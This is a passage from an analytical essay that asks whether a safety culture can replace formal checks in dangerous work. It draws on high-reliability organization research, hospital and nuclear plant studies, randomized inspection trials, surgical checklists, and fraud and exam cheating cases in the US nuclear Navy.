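| Preoccupation with failure | Study every failure and near miss, and treat a quiet period as a reason for suspicion | Required event reports |
| Reluctance to simplify | Bring in different kinds of expertise and argue over explanations | Concurrence and recorded dissent |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep asking whether known causes explain what the system is doing | Repeated readings of the landing settings |
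| Commitment to resilience | Practice for surprises and form new teams quickly | Graded emergency drills |
| Loosely specified structure | Let the person with the relevant expertise decide, and let anyone stop work | The written right to stop operations |

None of the five items on the list is called "written procedures" or "inspection", although every organization the Berkeley group studied had both. Researchers tend to report what surprises them. Rochlin's team expected the ship's crew to follow written procedures, so it wrote at length about the occasions when the crew did not. Dietterich's summary does mention checks and balances and frequent adversarial reviews, but a manager could easily read the list as a set of attitudes and train people in them without setting up any of the checks.

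These attitudes can also disappear quickly. In February 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced underneath a Japanese training ship near Hawaii and sank it, killing nine people. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American anesthesia patient safety foundation, notes that the sonar operator and a control technician did not question their captain, although their job descriptions required them to. It concludes that the boat went from high to low reliability within hours. A written duty to speak up is a formal rule, but it works only if a junior sailor dares to contradict the captain, which supports the precondition claim for rules of this kind. Repeating settings on a carrier takes much less courage, because correcting a wrong number is routine for everyone.

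### Objections and replies

The Berkeley group chose organizations that had already succeeded, so it could not show that their habits caused the success. *Organizing for Reliability*, a retrospective on the original research, adds that the group studied parts of larger organizations, and that flight operations do not represent everything a carrier does. La Porte and Thomas did not claim that Diablo Canyon was typical, since its owner was one of about 70 utilities together operating 110 reactors. *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants* (Bourrier, 1996) compared crews at two plants with the group's descriptions, but two plants are still a very small sample.

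The group's defense is that it was trying to learn how such organizations could work at all, so it made sense to study ones that did. This answers part of the objection well. Successful organizations are also the right place to look for one that succeeds without formal checks. But finding checks in all of them doesn't prove that each check is useful. *Organizing for Reliability* describes a gun crew whose drill still included a step for holding the horses, though the crew no longer had any. When an inspector asked about the step, nobody knew its purpose until a veteran of the First World War explained it.

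In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied American nuclear forces. They had strict discipline, constant training, layers of safeguards and no accidental nuclear explosion, but Sagan found many near-accidents in their records. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors because they thought war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

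Sagan also found dedicated people getting around safeguards. During the same crisis, officers in Montana rushed the first Minuteman missiles into service and worked around a control meant to prevent a single launch center from firing them, because they sincerely believed the country needed the missiles at once. In another case, an added protection created a danger. A B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland in 1968 while keeping watch on an early-warning radar. If one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders might have mistaken it for a Soviet attack on the radar.

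La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had never claimed that good organizations were immune to accidents. Defenders can also say that the last safeguard held each time, though Sagan thought luck played a large part. He argues persuasively that a clean record can hide many narrow escapes, which is also a reason to be cautious about classified naval records. His cases don't support relying on conviction instead of checks, because the missile crews had plenty of conviction and still bypassed a safeguard.

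The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), published after the accident at Three Mile Island, that some systems would have accidents no matter how well people ran them. In these systems, parts affect one another in ways that operators can't foresee (interactive complexity), and one failure leads to another before anyone can step in (tight coupling). Complexity calls for decisions by the people closest to the problem, while tight coupling calls for central control, and he thought no organization could provide both.

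*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarizes HRO researchers' answer to Perrow. An organization can centralize its goals and its concern for safety while leaving many decisions to operators, much as an aircraft carrier does. A formal rule can also loosen coupling. If controllers keep aircraft five miles apart, one late instruction need not cause a collision. An organization therefore has some control over Perrow's conditions, though more in air traffic than inside a reactor.

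Williams and Yampolskiy also describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories. Shrivastava's group argues that an accident may be inevitable if a system runs forever, but that this hardly matters if the expected time until an accident is much longer than the system's life. The danger is that people slowly drift away from written procedures because shortcuts are efficient, and then face an emergency that requires the close coordination they no longer practice. The complacency that the Navy found in SUBSAFE in the 1980s looks like this kind of drift. La Porte himself saw Perrow's approach as a useful answer to leaders with unrealistic confidence in their systems.

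If Perrow is right about a particular system, more care will not make it safe, and another layer of checks might make it harder to understand. The remedy would be to redesign the system or stop using it. Rickover's choice of simple, well-understood reactors with wide safety margins is at least consistent with that advice.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, and Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticized the definition of a high-reliability organization. Roberts had suggested counting how many times an organization could have failed catastrophically but didn't, and calling it highly reliable if the answer was in the tens of thousands. Nearly any organization that does something dangerous every day would pass this test. An airline industry that crashed one flight in every 20,000 could pass, yet with 30 million flights a year it would have 1,500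 crashes.

Many later writers responded by defining high-reliability organizations (HROs) in terms of their habits or their effort to be reliable, instead of their accident counts. This avoids the arithmetic problem, but meeting the new definition doesn't show how safe an organization is, so someone still has to show that the habits reduce accidents.

Leveson also argued that reliability and safety are different. A part can do what its designers intended and still cause a disaster. Thresher's reactor worked as designed when it shut down. She also pointed out that a carrier in peacetime can stop flying when conditions become dangerous, whereas organizations under stronger pressure to produce may not have that choice. This seems right, and it limits how far anyone should generalize from the flight deck.

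### Trades that rely on personal skill

René Amalberti, a French physician who has studied safety in aviation and medicine, offers a better way to look for an exception, because he includes dangerous work that depends on individual judgment. He distinguishes trades that depend on personal skill from HROs and from ultra-safe systems. The rates below are orders of magnitude.

| Type of work | Examples | What people mainly rely on | Rough rate of serious accidents |
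|---|---|---|---|
| Personal skill | High-altitude climbing, deep-sea fishing | The expert's own judgment | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| HRO | Carrier flight decks, firefighting | A trained team that adapts within procedures | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Ultra-safe | Scheduled airlines, civilian nuclear power | Standard procedures, supervision and engineered barriers | Better than 1 in 1 million |

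These rates are per expedition for climbers, per year for fishermen and per flight for airline passengers. A little over 1 percent of the climbers who went above base camp on Everest between 1921 and 2006 died. Commercial fishing in the United States has killed roughly one worker in 1,000 each year. Scheduled airlines have less than one fatal accident per million flights. The differences would still be large under almost any reasonable choice of common unit.

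Climbers and skippers care about staying alive as much as anyone, and they are often extraordinarily skilled. They are the clearest example of people who manage serious danger with few formal checks, and they have by far the worst safety record of the three groups. However, much of that record comes from natural hazards that inspections can't remove, such as the thin air on Everest.

Amalberti doesn't recommend running every trade like an airline. A fishing skipper who stops whenever a rulebook says to may catch nothing, and people who always follow procedures can lose the ability to cope when no procedure fits. This is probably the best argument against adding checks without limit. But Amalberti accepts more accidents in exchange for flexibility, and doesn't claim that skill alone can match an airline's safety record.

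Crab fishing in the Bering Sea comes closer to a test, because the government added a check to an existing trade. Crews often loaded so many heavy steel traps that their boats became unstable, even though the skippers' own lives were at stake. In 1999 the US Coast Guard began examining boats at the dock before the season opened, and the fleet's death rate in the following years was less than half its 1990s level. Part of the improvement must have had another cause, since in 2005 the government also replaced the race to catch crab with individual quotas, which removed a reason to sail in bad weather.

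The Berkeley group's cases also differ from one another under Amalberti's categories. He puts civilian nuclear power among the ultra-safe systems, and Diablo Canyon, with its thousands of procedures, has more in common with those than with a flight deck. Naval Reactors has features of both, since its crews work at sea under military pressure but follow written requirements that seldom allow exceptions.

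### Other possible exceptions

Private pilots have strong reasons to fly safely, but their safety record is much worse than that of scheduled airlines. They risk their own lives on every flight, and many take great pride in good airmanship. They need a license and regular inspections of the aircraft, but, unlike on an airline flight, no dispatcher has to agree that the flight is safe. In the United States, private and other noncommercial flying has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, many times the rate for scheduled airlines. Small aircraft often have one engine and one pilot, so the difference isn't all due to checks, but private flying doesn't show that conviction can produce an excellent record.

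Some companies have shown that people can work well with few managers, but these companies are still subject to outside checks. Buurtzorg, a Dutch home-nursing organization, has thousands of nurses who work in small teams without a boss, and it has earned high ratings from patients. Its nurses are licensed, however, and work under a national health inspectorate, and a mistake normally harms one patient. W. L. Gore, an American manufacturer known for its loose hierarchy, must still give regulators test results for the medical implants it makes.

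The Dutch town of Drachten removed the traffic lights and most of the signs from a busy junction, and accidents fell. This is the best example here of an authority removing a formal control and getting a better result. But the town also rebuilt the junction at the same time, adding a roundabout that made drivers slow down. The drivers were members of the public with no special safety culture, and the new layout protected them even if they were careless. The case supports replacing some rules with better design, though at low speed a mistake is much less likely to kill anyone.

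Government regulators sometimes inspect a company less when they trust it. La Porte and Thomas mention a program that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, began in 1982. It lets companies with exemplary records take over many of the regulator's tasks, including inspections and the investigation of complaints. At Diablo Canyon, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had reduced its resident inspectors from two to one by the time La Porte and Thomas published their account, and people attributed this to the plant's good record. These cases support the weak substitute claim, that an organization with a good record needs somewhat fewer outside checks. In the 1982 program, the company's own staff do the inspections instead, and Diablo Canyon still had one resident inspector and a large quality staff.

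## Surveys and experiments that measure culture and checks together

Field researchers can describe how people use a rule, but not how many accidents the rule prevents. To estimate that, researchers need to compare many similar workplaces that differ in culture, checks or both. Hospitals are useful for this because a large hospital has dozens of units doing comparable work, and medical errors are common enough to count.

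### Hospital units

Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, studied 78 units in ten American Catholic hospitals. Nurses in each unit rated on a seven-point scale how much their colleagues did things such as discuss errors and question the usual way of working. The unit's manager reported whether most patients were on care pathways, which are standard written plans for treating a condition. The researchers then counted the medication errors each unit reported over the next six months, which averaged 12 per unit.

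Their statistical model predicts the logarithm of the number of errors, so its effects multiply instead of adding. The coefficient is −0.12 for using pathways and −0.82 for the combination of pathways and good habits. The second coefficient bears on the three claims. It is negative, which means that pathways are associated with a larger reduction in errors in units with better habits. If good habits replaced written plans, it would be positive, because pathways would matter less in units with good habits.

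For a unit whose rating for habits is 0.35 points (one standard deviation) above average, using pathways changes the logarithm of its predicted errors by −0.12 − (0.82 × 0.35), or −0.41. Since e^(−0.41) is about 0.67, that means about a third fewer errors than in a similar unit without pathways. For a unit 0.35 points below average, the change is −0.12 + (0.82 × 0.35), or +0.17, which means about 18 percent more errors. The table applies all the relevant coefficients to units that would report 10 errors with average habits and no pathways.

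| Errors predicted in six months | Weak habits | Average habits | Strong habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few patients on pathways | 9.6 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| Most patients on pathways | 11.3 | 8.9 | 7.0 |

Only units with both good habits and pathways did much better. Better habits made almost no difference in units without pathways, and pathways didn't help units with weak habits, where the small increase could easily be due to chance. These results support the complement claim, and the weak-habits column also matches the precondition claim's prediction.

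The study's main weakness is that it counted reported errors. Earlier research had found that hospital reporting systems captured only 5 to 15 percent of medication errors, and nurses decide what to report. In the same model, units reported about 21 percent more errors for each additional point of nurses' trust in their manager. Trusted managers are unlikely to make nurses careless, so the nurses were probably more willing to report. Naveh, Katz-Navon and Stern (2006), in *Readiness to report medical treatment errors*, also found that a department's safety climate may affect how it uses the reporting system.

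Vogus and Sutcliffe cited two findings that make it less likely that reporting explains the whole result. Managers gave lower safety ratings to units with many reported errors, and earlier research had linked good habits to fewer patient falls, which are harder to hide. But nobody assigned pathways to units at random, so units that adopted them may also have been better run in ways the survey missed.

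Naveh, Katz-Navon and Stern (2005), an Israeli team, found a similar dependence on managers. Their *Treatment Errors in Healthcare* covered 21 units in one hospital, and they checked the results in 15 units of another. Procedures that staff considered suitable for their work, and frequent, clear safety information, reduced errors only when managers practiced safety themselves. This is close to the precondition claim, although managers' attitudes mattered most. A later study of 54 Belgian nursing teams, reported in Infection Control Today's *patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk*, also looked at whether head nurses' actions matched what they told their staff.

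The same Israeli researchers, Katz-Navon, Naveh and Stern, surveyed 632 people in 46 hospital units for *Safety climate in health care organizations* (2005). Units made more errors when their safety procedures had either too little detail or too much. A nurse with forty steps to follow for a routine injection may skip some, possibly including important ones.

*Attitude is everything* (Steyrer, Schiffinger and colleagues, 2013) measured both culture and formal tools in 57 intensive care units, for 48 hours each, and found that only culture mattered. Staff recorded errors as they happened on a form at each patient's bedside, which avoids some of the problems with hospital reporting systems. The researchers surveyed nurses and doctors about safety and asked which of six kinds of formal tool each unit had: a mission statement on patient safety, regular audits, an incident reporting system, safety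 training, checklists, and barcodes or similar electronic checks on medicines.

In the average unit, errors affected 44 percent of patients. Units with better attitudes toward safety had fewer errors (a correlation of −0.44, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship), and units with heavier workloads had more (0.40). None of the six tools was associated with significantly fewer errors, and units with regular audits had somewhat more. Barcodes were associated with more errors in units with good attitudes and fewer in units with poor attitudes.

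This is the best survey evidence for relying on attitudes, but it is weak evidence against the tools. The researchers recorded only whether a unit had a tool, not whether anyone used it well. Since 51 of the 57 units had checklists, only six units without them were available for comparison. Only 11 had regular audits, and a hospital may have started auditing a unit because it was making mistakes. Steyrer and colleagues suggested that staff with good attitudes might use barcodes more faithfully and therefore catch more errors. They had expected the attitudes and tools to reinforce each other, but their data mostly showed no such effect.

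The study also found that the benefit of a good safety climate was about as large as the harm from a heavy workload. An organization that relies on dedicated people working long hours, as Naval Reactors does, may therefore lose some of the benefit of their dedication.

### Safety culture at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants operate under nearly the same formal checks, including a single regulator, resident inspectors and thousands of procedures. If their safety records vary with their cultures, then culture still matters under those checks.

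In 2010, researchers surveyed 2,876 people at 63 sites, or 97 percent of the operating nuclear plant sites in the United States. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared each site's average answers with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011. Sites with higher scores tended to have fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns, with a correlation of −0.37 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011. Squaring these correlations shows that the survey scores accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in shutdowns between sites in 2010 and 7 percent in 2011.

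The overall score was significantly related to six of the 11 measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, but only three were related to it in both years. The rate of accidents that injured workers was unrelated to the score in either year. Some of the other measures depend on inspectors' judgments, which an impression of the plant's culture could influence, but whether a reactor shuts down does not.

The survey divided safety culture into nine parts. One was personal responsibility, measured by statements like "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns." The average answer was 6.54 out of 7. This part had the weakest relationship with plant performance because nearly everyone at every plant agreed. A questioning attitude, measured by whether people promptly identified and reported conditions that could affect safety, had a much stronger relationship. Sites that scored higher on it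 had fewer safety complaints to the regulator, with correlations of −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011.

Asking staff how much they care is therefore unlikely to reveal much about an organization, because workers at a poorly run plant may say they care just as sincerely. Asking them what their colleagues do is more informative.

Morrow and colleagues warned that their results don't show that culture caused better performance. Staff at a plant that has just had several shutdowns are probably discouraged and rate its safety culture lower. Measuring performance a year after the survey reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a plant with old equipment may perform badly in both years.

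*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) examined this problem by combining earlier studies from many industries. Safety climate is what workers think of their organization's safety policies, procedures and practices, and researchers often use it as a measure of culture. The average correlation was −0.24 when studies measured a group's climate before counting injuries, and −0.29 when they counted injuries first. These figures are too close, and rest on too few studies, to show that one direction is stronger. But past injuries evidently predict climate at least as well as climate predicts later injuries.

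Workers' opinion of their managers' commitment to safety predicted later injuries (−0.30) better than past injuries predicted that opinion (−0.22), which is some evidence that culture is a cause. The relationship between safety climate and later injuries weakened as researchers counted injuries over a longer period. A good survey result may therefore go out of date, much as the care that followed the loss of Thresher had faded by the 1980s.

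Beus and colleagues also found that many surveys asked about things other than climate, especially how dangerous the job was. Roofing is dangerous whatever the employer's attitude, so roofers tend to report more danger and also get hurt more often. Such questions make the link between climate and injuries look stronger than it is.

Even a well-designed safety climate survey partly measures formal checks. Workers who say that their company has good safety procedures and follows them are describing those checks as well as shared beliefs. A correlation between climate scores and injuries therefore can't show that shared beliefs would prevent injuries without formal checks.

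Newer studies often find larger effects, but they usually rely on workers' own ratings. *Association of safety climate with safety performance in pre-hospital emergency health services*, a 2025 survey of ambulance and other emergency staff, found that climate explained 23 percent of the variation in safety performance scores. Workers who feel good about their employer may rate both climate and performance highly. *Enhancing hospital safety* (2025) found an even stronger link but warned that research had not yet established climate as the cause.

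### Random inspections and independent auditors

A government can randomly choose which workplaces to inspect, but researchers can't randomly assign a workplace its culture. California's workplace safety agency selected workplaces for inspection at random in some dangerous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

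The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries afterward and 26 percent lower injury costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or made companies more likely to close. Because workplaces were chosen for inspection at random, a difference in culture is unlikely to explain the results. These were ordinary businesses, and inspections helped without anyone first improving their attitude toward safety.

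The same researchers later studied a national program in which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration also chose some workplaces at random for inspection. They estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*). This similar result from a different program makes the earlier one more credible.

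These findings fit poorly with the strong precondition claim, which says that adding checks to an indifferent workforce does almost no good. Some of the inspected companies must have been indifferent to safety. However, the researchers didn't measure culture, so all of the benefit could have come from companies that already cared and needed someone to point out a missing guard rail. The 9 percent reduction is also modest, and an occasional visit by an outsider is a much weaker check than Naval Reactors' resident inspectors.

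A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested auditors' independence. The state required certain factories to have auditors measure their pollution, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad results could lose a customer. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for 233 factories, chosen at random from 473.

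The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate reports. The remaining factories kept the old system, under which auditors reported that 7 percent exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did.

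Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly when the factory wasn't their customer. Their personal integrity was presumably the same on both jobs, so the difference came from how they were chosen, paid and checked.

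The trial is among the strongest evidence that the design of a check can matter more than the character of the people who do it. It also explains why Naval Reactors' inspectors don't report to the shipyards. But the trial changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements had the largest effect. The auditors were also under commercial pressure to lie, and removing that pressure would improve reports less where auditors already told the truth.

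In another Gujarat experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four researchers helped the regulator double the number of inspections at some factories, and compliance barely improved. The regulator had already been aiming many of its inspections at factories it suspected of violations, and the extra random visits found fewer extreme polluters. An organization may improve its checks more by making them independent than by making them more frequent.

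### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgery checklist is an inexpensive formal check. The surgical team pauses before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the number of sponges. Hospitals around the world have used almost the same list, with very different results.

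Atul Gawande, Alex Haynes and colleagues tested a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They reported in 2009 that after the hospitals introduced the checklist, the death rate fell from 1.5 percent to 0.8 percent and the rate of major complications fell from 11 percent to 7 percent. The study compared results before and after the change and had no control group, so other improvements may have contributed.

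A Norwegian trial dealt with that problem by introducing the checklist to surgical departments in a random order. Arvid Haugen and colleagues reported in 2015 that complications fell from 19.9 percent of operations to 11.5 percent. Deaths also fell, from 1.6 percent to 1.0 percent, but that difference could have been due to chance.

A much larger test followed in Ontario, which required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. The hospitals reported using it almost every time. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted the checklist. The death rate went from 0.71 percent to 0.65 percent, and the complication rate from 3.86 percent to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant.

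The Ontario study was large enough to detect an improvement like the one in the eight pilot hospitals, but it did not find one. This may be partly because Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with and because three months is a short time to learn a new routine. But the most likely explanation is that many teams completed the form without doing what was on it.

Researchers at a children's hospital in Texas watched 142 operations for which the hospital's records showed full compliance with the part of the checklist done before the first cut. The team did not carry out every item in any of them. The Ontario hospitals also reported their own checklist use, and nobody audited their figures.

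Training and voluntary effort seem to help. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a program to introduce the checklist with their staff's cooperation. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2017 that the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell there from 3.38 percent in 2010 to 2.84 percent in 2013, while at 44 other hospitals it rose from 3.50 to 3.71 percent. Since the 14 hospitals chose to finish the program, they may have been improving for other reasons. In the eight original hospitals, complications also tended to fall most where staff attitudes toward safety improved most.

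The checklist results favor the precondition claim, with a qualification. Ontario's surgeons surely cared whether their patients lived, but some may not have believed that this particular check was worth doing. People can be strongly committed to safety in general and still treat a safety form as a nuisance, especially when someone outside the operating room imposed it.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 by adopting Responsible Care, a program that required member companies to pledge to follow written codes on pollution, accident prevention and several other subjects. In the early years, nobody outside a company verified that it followed the codes, and the association didn't expel companies that fell short.

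In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies. Members improved more slowly than nonmembers. King and Lenox thought that a program without penalties could attract companies that wanted its reputation without changing much.

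A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) was less favorable to the program. They tried to account for the fact that companies chose whether to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. But in a separate paper that year, they estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by 69 percent.

The two results may differ because of who is harmed. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and kills its own workers, so managers have a reason to follow a code that prevents it. Pollution mostly harms the neighbors. A sincere promise probably works better when breaking it would also hurt the person who made it. From 1992, chemical plants were also subject to federal rules on preventing major accidents, so the members weren't relying on their codes alone.

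Responsible Care shows that outsiders couldn't infer better conduct on pollution from a company's public commitment. It doesn't show that a deeply held commitment to safety fails without outside checks, because a chief executive can sign a pledge without changing the culture at the plant. The trade association later required members to get independent certification.

### Taking checks away

Experiments that reduce checks are rare, and the best ones concern honesty instead of physical danger. One company paid its telephone fundraisers partly according to how many people agreed to donate, so they could earn more by claiming donations that nobody had promised. The company called some donors back to check. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), by Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor, describes what happened when the company varied how many false claims it detected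 at different call centers.

Many callers cheated more when the company caught less of it. But a substantial number didn't change their behavior, and those who thought the company treated its employees well were less likely to take advantage of this. These results support the weak substitute claim, because some people need less watching and good treatment may make them more common.

This result gives little support to the strong claim, because many callers still cheated and the company had no reliable way to identify them in advance. The experiment also tested only whether callers would lie for money, not how many honest mistakes the company caught by calling donors back.

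A trial at Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, came closer to testing what happens to physical safety when rules are removed. The trial is associated with Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Brisbane, who argues that many companies have too many safety rules and that these protect managers from blame more than they protect workers from injury. Some stores dropped company safety requirements and let staff decide how to handle hazards, while others kept them. By Dekker's account, injuries didn't rise in the stores that dropped the requirements, and staff there took more responsibility for safety.

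This is the most direct evidence for the strong claim in these studies, because somebody deliberately removed formal checks and nothing bad appears to have happened. It would not be surprising if many of the rules were useless, since companies add a rule after an accident and seldom remove one, and a shelf stacker probably knows more about a wobbly ladder than the person at headquarters who wrote the ladder policy.

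But the trial could have missed a real increase in injuries. Suppose that the group of stores without the rules and the comparison group would each normally have 100 injuries a year, and that removing the rules raised injuries by 20 percent. A one-year comparison would detect the increase only about a quarter of the time, because the number of injuries varies so much by chance. Deaths and permanent disabilities are much rarer in supermarkets, so a trial of this size could show almost nothing about them.

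The stores also kept many checks, including state safety law, food safety inspections and the requirement that manufacturers put guards on meat slicers. Being chosen for a trial by a well-known researcher may also have made managers pay more attention to safety than they would after the researchers left.

The result may generalize to other places where accidents are frequent, small and easy to see. If a store drops a rule about lifting boxes and more people hurt their backs, the manager will find out within months and can restore it. An organization with that kind of warning can take the risk of experimenting, and probably should, because useless rules take up time and lead people to ignore the useful ones. But a submarine crew that stopped checking pipe joints might see no difference for twenty years, and the loss of the boat could be the first sign that the check had mattered.

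## Falsified records and exam cheating in the nuclear Navy

Sailors on the submarine USS Hampton were required to analyze the reactor's cooling water every day, since the wrong chemistry can wear away the plant. By the autumn of 2007, they had skipped the analysis for more than a month and falsified the records to hide it, according to HeraldNet's *Sailors skipped nuclear sub safety checks*. Submariners call falsifying a log "radioing" it, so the practice was probably not new.

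### Reactor water and answer keys

A chief petty officer from Hampton's squadron exposed the fraud during a routine inspection, while the crew was preparing for its yearly reactor examination. A Navy Times story quoted by the blogger edschweppe reported that, according to the admiral in charge of the submarine force, the chief noticed irregularities and "began pulling the thread". Supervision aboard the ship had failed. An unnamed source told the newspaper that the officer running the division knew about the skipped tests. The captain apparently did not, and the Navy relieved him because his oversight had missed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Commander of nuclear sub is relieved of duty after lapses* (2007).

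Investigators later found that the falsification had lasted much longer than a month. The crew had falsified weekly chemical tests as far back as November 2006, and people aboard had cheated on officer advancement exams, according to Fox News' *11 aboard Navy sub disciplined for fraud, cheating*. The Navy disciplined 11 people and found no damage to the reactor core.

*USS Hampton Investigation Report Released* (2008), a blog post by a former submarine engineer officer, quotes the Navy's explanation from the admiral commanding the Pacific submarine force, who wrote that the captain had "set unachievable standards", tolerated no failure and berated people in public. Investigators also concluded that one officer, whose name they blacked out, had feigned ignorance so that he could deny knowing.

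The next large case was at the site in Charleston, South Carolina, where Naval Reactors trains operators on two converted submarines. Instructors there must also qualify on the training reactor. On one of the submarines, senior enlisted instructors had been cheating on the written exam for engineering watch supervisor since at least 2007.

Robert Burns's *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (2014), written for the Associated Press, describes how the sailors cheated. Someone investigators never identified took a master file of questions and answers from a Navy computer. The sailors called it the "Pencil Files" and passed it around on thumb drives, disks and personal email. It held all 600 answers to five versions of the test, and a "Pencil Number" told each candidate which version to expect. The site used the five versions in a predictable order and had barely changed the questions since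 2004, although written rules required frequent changes.

A sailor reported the scheme in February 2014. The Navy first guessed that 20 to 30 people were involved and eventually implicated 78. It expelled 34 and suspended the punishment of two more. Admiral John Richardson, then the director of Naval Reactors, cleared another 32, and ten were still under criminal investigation when the Navy published its report that August.

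### Steel and welds

The longest fraud took place at a supplier, Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, which made steel castings for submarine hulls. The Navy required tests of the castings' strength and toughness. From 1985 to 2017, Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, changed failing results to passing ones for more than 240 batches, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy. The steel went to 30 submarines, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022).

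The metallurgist's motive is not entirely clear. The War Zone's *Metallurgist admits to falsifying Navy submarine steel strength test results* reports the government's account that she thought it "stupid" to test steel at −100°F, and her lawyer's statement that greed was not her motive. She was not an obvious suspect, as an industry society had called her a "world-class expert", according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy's Leading Supplier of High-Strength Submarine Steel Provided Subpar Metal* (2020). The judge who sentenced her to 30 months in prison called the falsification a crime of "pride and ego", because she thought she knew better than the people who set the standards.

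The Maritime Executive's *Metallurgist pleads guilty to faking tests on U.S. nuclear sub steel* recounts that a new laboratory manager took over in May 2017 and reported that somebody had altered the test cards. Bradken told the Navy, but then suggested that the discrepancies were not fraud, which hindered the Navy's investigation. The company admitted this in the settlement described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). Nobody has alleged that a hull failed, but the Navy spent nearly $14 million, including 50,000 hours of engineering work, to assess the risk.

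In September 2024 Newport News Shipbuilding, which builds nuclear carriers and submarines, announced that some of its welders had knowingly violated procedures. Other shipbuilders had discovered the bad welds, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). Janes reported that the welders had not heated the metal for long enough, or at all. The company said fewer than two dozen welders were involved and ruled out malicious intent, so haste, or a belief that the step didn't matter, is a likelier reason. Its chief executive told investors that it was "a process issue", which doesn't fit the shipyard president's statement that people had violated procedures knowingly.

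The Navy confirmed defects on three vessels, including the submarine USS Hyman G. Rickover, and was examining welds on 23 more, according to Air Force Times' *Navy identifies three vessels impacted by faulty shipyard weld work* (2024). The Navy judged the three vessels safe to operate and asked the Justice Department to look into possible false claims by the shipyard.

### Careful selection still lets cheating in

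The Charleston instructors had been through more selection and training than most people in the Navy. They had qualified on a reactor as students and again on a ship, and were qualifying for about the third time. Richardson explained this the day after he learned of the cheating, at a briefing transcribed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Press Briefing with Chief of Naval Operations Adm. Greenert* (2014). He estimated that those involved were less than 1 percent of the program's 16,000 sailors.

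That estimate was right but less reassuring than it sounds. The 46 people whom the Navy had punished or was still investigating in August were about 0.3 percent of the program. If cheats were spread evenly at that rate, we would expect about one among the roughly 300 instructors at the site, and about three even if turnover had brought a thousand instructors through in seven years.

Either the cheating was concentrated in one place, or people elsewhere were cheating undetected. Richardson said he at first doubted that it was confined to one unit, but changed his mind after an investigation that interviewed more than 800 people. If he was right, the explanation can't simply be that selection interviews failed to screen out a few dishonest people. An answer key passes from friend to friend, and each person who uses it makes it more awkward for the next to refuse. The submarine USS Memphis lost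 about 10 percent of its crew to discipline after the Navy discovered a cheating ring there in 2010, according to the Press Herald.

People can also bring bad habits with them. Two junior sailors who faked fitness scores on their first day at the nuclear school in Charleston told investigators they had learned to do it at boot camp (Navy Times, *RDCs pushed recruits to cheat on boot camp PT*, 2015). An academic interview is unlikely to detect such habits.

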